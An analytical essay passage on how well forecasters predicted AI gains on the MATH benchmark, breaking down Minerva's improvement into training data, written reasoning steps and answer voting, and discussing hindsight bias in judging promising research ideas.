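Steinhardt noted the odd effect of the release date. If Google had published one day later, the best published score on the whole test set would still have been GPT-2's 6.9%, according to Lewkowycz and colleagues, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. The advance would have been just as real, so a contest with one fixed date is a noisy measure of whether people foresaw it.

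One reader of Steinhardt's post thought the forecasts should have been less confident, because there were hardly any results on MATH in the summer of 2021 and GPT-3's came from a prompt without worked steps. The reader also suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks had risen after those benchmarks were introduced. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader concluded that forecasters should have given a score as high as 80% on MATH a probability of more than 5%, but admitted to reasoning this way only after seeing the result.

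### Where Minerva's points came from

Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on 38.5 billion tokens of technical text, almost all from mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Google kept the formulas in this text, which ordinary web collections often lose. The model received a few worked solutions in its prompt and wrote out its steps. Its best scores came from taking a majority vote among its answers. The table shows the results for the largest version, with 540 billion weights.

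| Model and method | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU science and maths questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8.8% | 56.5% | 58.7% |
| Minerva, after training on technical text | 33.6% | 58.8% | 63.9% |
| Minerva, with a vote among many solutions | 50.3% | 78.5% | 75.0% |

Minerva beat the previous record on MATH by 43.4 points. Training on technical text accounts for 24.8 of those points, and voting among its solutions accounts for 16.7. The remaining gap of only 1.9 points is between PaLM, which already wrote out its steps, and the 2021 record from a much smaller GPT-2 that answered directly. These shares depend on the order in which the parts are added. For instance, voting among PaLM's solutions might have gained more or fewer points than voting among Minerva's.

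The 1.9-point difference between GPT-2 and PaLM does not measure the value of written steps, because GPT-2 had trained on the 7,500 MATH problems, while PaLM saw only four examples in its prompt. The main results also leave out Minerva's score on MATH when it answers directly, so they do not show how much the steps helped. They do show that written steps and a very large model were not enough by themselves to score well. The smallest Minerva, with about 8 billion weights, scored 14.1% with a single solution to each problem, more than the largest PaLM.

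The exam questions in the last column are closer to a direct test, because PaLM and Minerva picked answers without writing steps, and only the voting results used written solutions. Steps and voting together added 11.1 points for the largest Minerva and 7.8 for the smallest. Training on technical text added 5.2 for the largest. Steps and voting were always used together, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

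Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model, with the same four worked solutions. It scored 19.1% on MATH with a single attempt, above the forecasters' 12.7%. GPT-3 had scored 5.2% in 2021 with examples that showed only answers. OpenAI had changed the model since then, so the worked steps may explain only part of the difference. Still, the davinci-002 result suggests that the forecast would have been too low even without Minerva's special training, if someone had tried worked solutions on a public model before the deadline.

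Data and steps are also harder to separate than the table suggests. When Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the web pages for copies of test problems, many of the closest matches came from homework-help sites with questions and solutions. Training on such pages gives a model practice in predicting the next line of a worked solution. Some of the 24.8 points may therefore come from Minerva learning to write better steps, which Hendrycks and colleagues had said was missing in 2021.

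None of the questions in that search matched the 100 test problems on which Minerva was most confident, so memorised solutions probably don't explain the score. An estimated 8% of the correct answers from the 62-billion-weight version rested on wrong or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% for the hardest problems.

### A second forecast, with the steps in view

In July 2022, Steinhardt's research group spent an hour estimating how much further the MATH score could rise in a year. The evidence for written steps was already public, so this exercise shows how informed people interpreted it. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) lists the possible sources of improvement with a guess for each.

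| Possible improvement | Steinhardt's guess |
|---|---|
| Choosing among solutions better than by a vote | 8 points easy to imagine, up to 25 |
| Training on more data | About 5 points |
| Training a model like PaLM more efficiently | About 4 points, if anyone did it |
| Better chains of thought | 3 to 5 points easy to imagine, up to 10 |

He expected so much from a better way of choosing among answers because the 62-billion-parameter Minerva, given 256 attempts at each problem, produced at least one correct and properly reasoned solution for at least 68% of them. The vote picked the right answer for only 43.4%.

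His median forecast for June 2023 was 73%. The official result was 69.6%, achieved by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. Their score of 78%, which used the step grader, did not count because the grader's training data broke the contest's rules. He had a mechanism to reason about and a recent score to start from, and he did far better than the forecasters of 2021, though one good forecast could be luck.

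Steinhardt was less successful at predicting the causes of the rise. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), he guessed that about 8 points came from training GPT-4 on its own correct step-by-step solutions. Lightman and colleagues had meant this training only to teach the model a format, so his estimate is based on gains that another group had seen on GSM8K. If the estimate is right, better chains of thought contributed more than he had found easy to imagine, though the amount was still within his range. In 2022 he had mentioned that developers could train models to write better steps, but he gave this less weight than a better way to choose among finished solutions. His forecast covered one year, and training by reward took two more years to produce o1.

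Other forecasters learned more slowly. In a separate 2022 tournament, experienced general forecasters predicted the 2024 score on MATH. In the first round, around July, their 95th percentile was only 55%, because they had not foreseen Minerva. AI experts did better, perhaps because they heard about Minerva in time. Steinhardt concluded in 2022 that experts were worse than forecasters at predicting AI progress, but later results changed his mind. The experts' formal probabilities were fairly good, although their casual remarks had been poor forecasts.

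### Hindsight and the ideas that nobody remembers

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was and to credit the winning idea with whatever happened around it. Minerva may be an example. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) attributes its gains largely to chain-of-thought prompting and sampling several answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues called the training data the main novelty of their paper, and on MATH it added more points than voting among the sampled answers did. Google Research's *Minerva* announcement also credits the data and the model's size, along with prompting and voting. The 2026 summary may simply be a mistake, but it is an easy mistake to make now that written reasoning steps are famous.

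The list of seven signs has a similar weakness. It was drawn up after o1 and R1, when it was easy to pick out features that written steps happened to have. The comparison with the Neural Turing Machine only partly corrects for this, because that idea is also famous and widely studied. Most promising ideas from 2021 left too few records to check which signs they showed.

A sign predicts success less well when many unsuccessful ideas share it. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 ideas in a field look promising in one year and 2 of them later become central. If both of those ideas and half of the other 98 perform much worse when researchers remove the new component, then 51 ideas show this sign and only 2 of them, about 4%, succeed. If a rarer sign, such as gains that grow with model size, appears in both successful ideas and 10 of the others, then 2 of the 12 ideas with that sign succeed, or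 about 17%.

Combining these three signs adds less evidence than it seems to, because they largely reflect the same fact. Written steps worked with existing networks, which is why amateurs could discover them and researchers could test them on models of many sizes.

Nobody has measured the real proportions for the ideas of 2021. Researchers could do this by having people who don't know the outcomes record which signs appear in every paper from one conference, then checking years later which ideas other groups still use. Until then, the estimate that an idea with a sign like growth with model size is four times as likely to succeed as one with a sign like a large loss rests on invented numbers.
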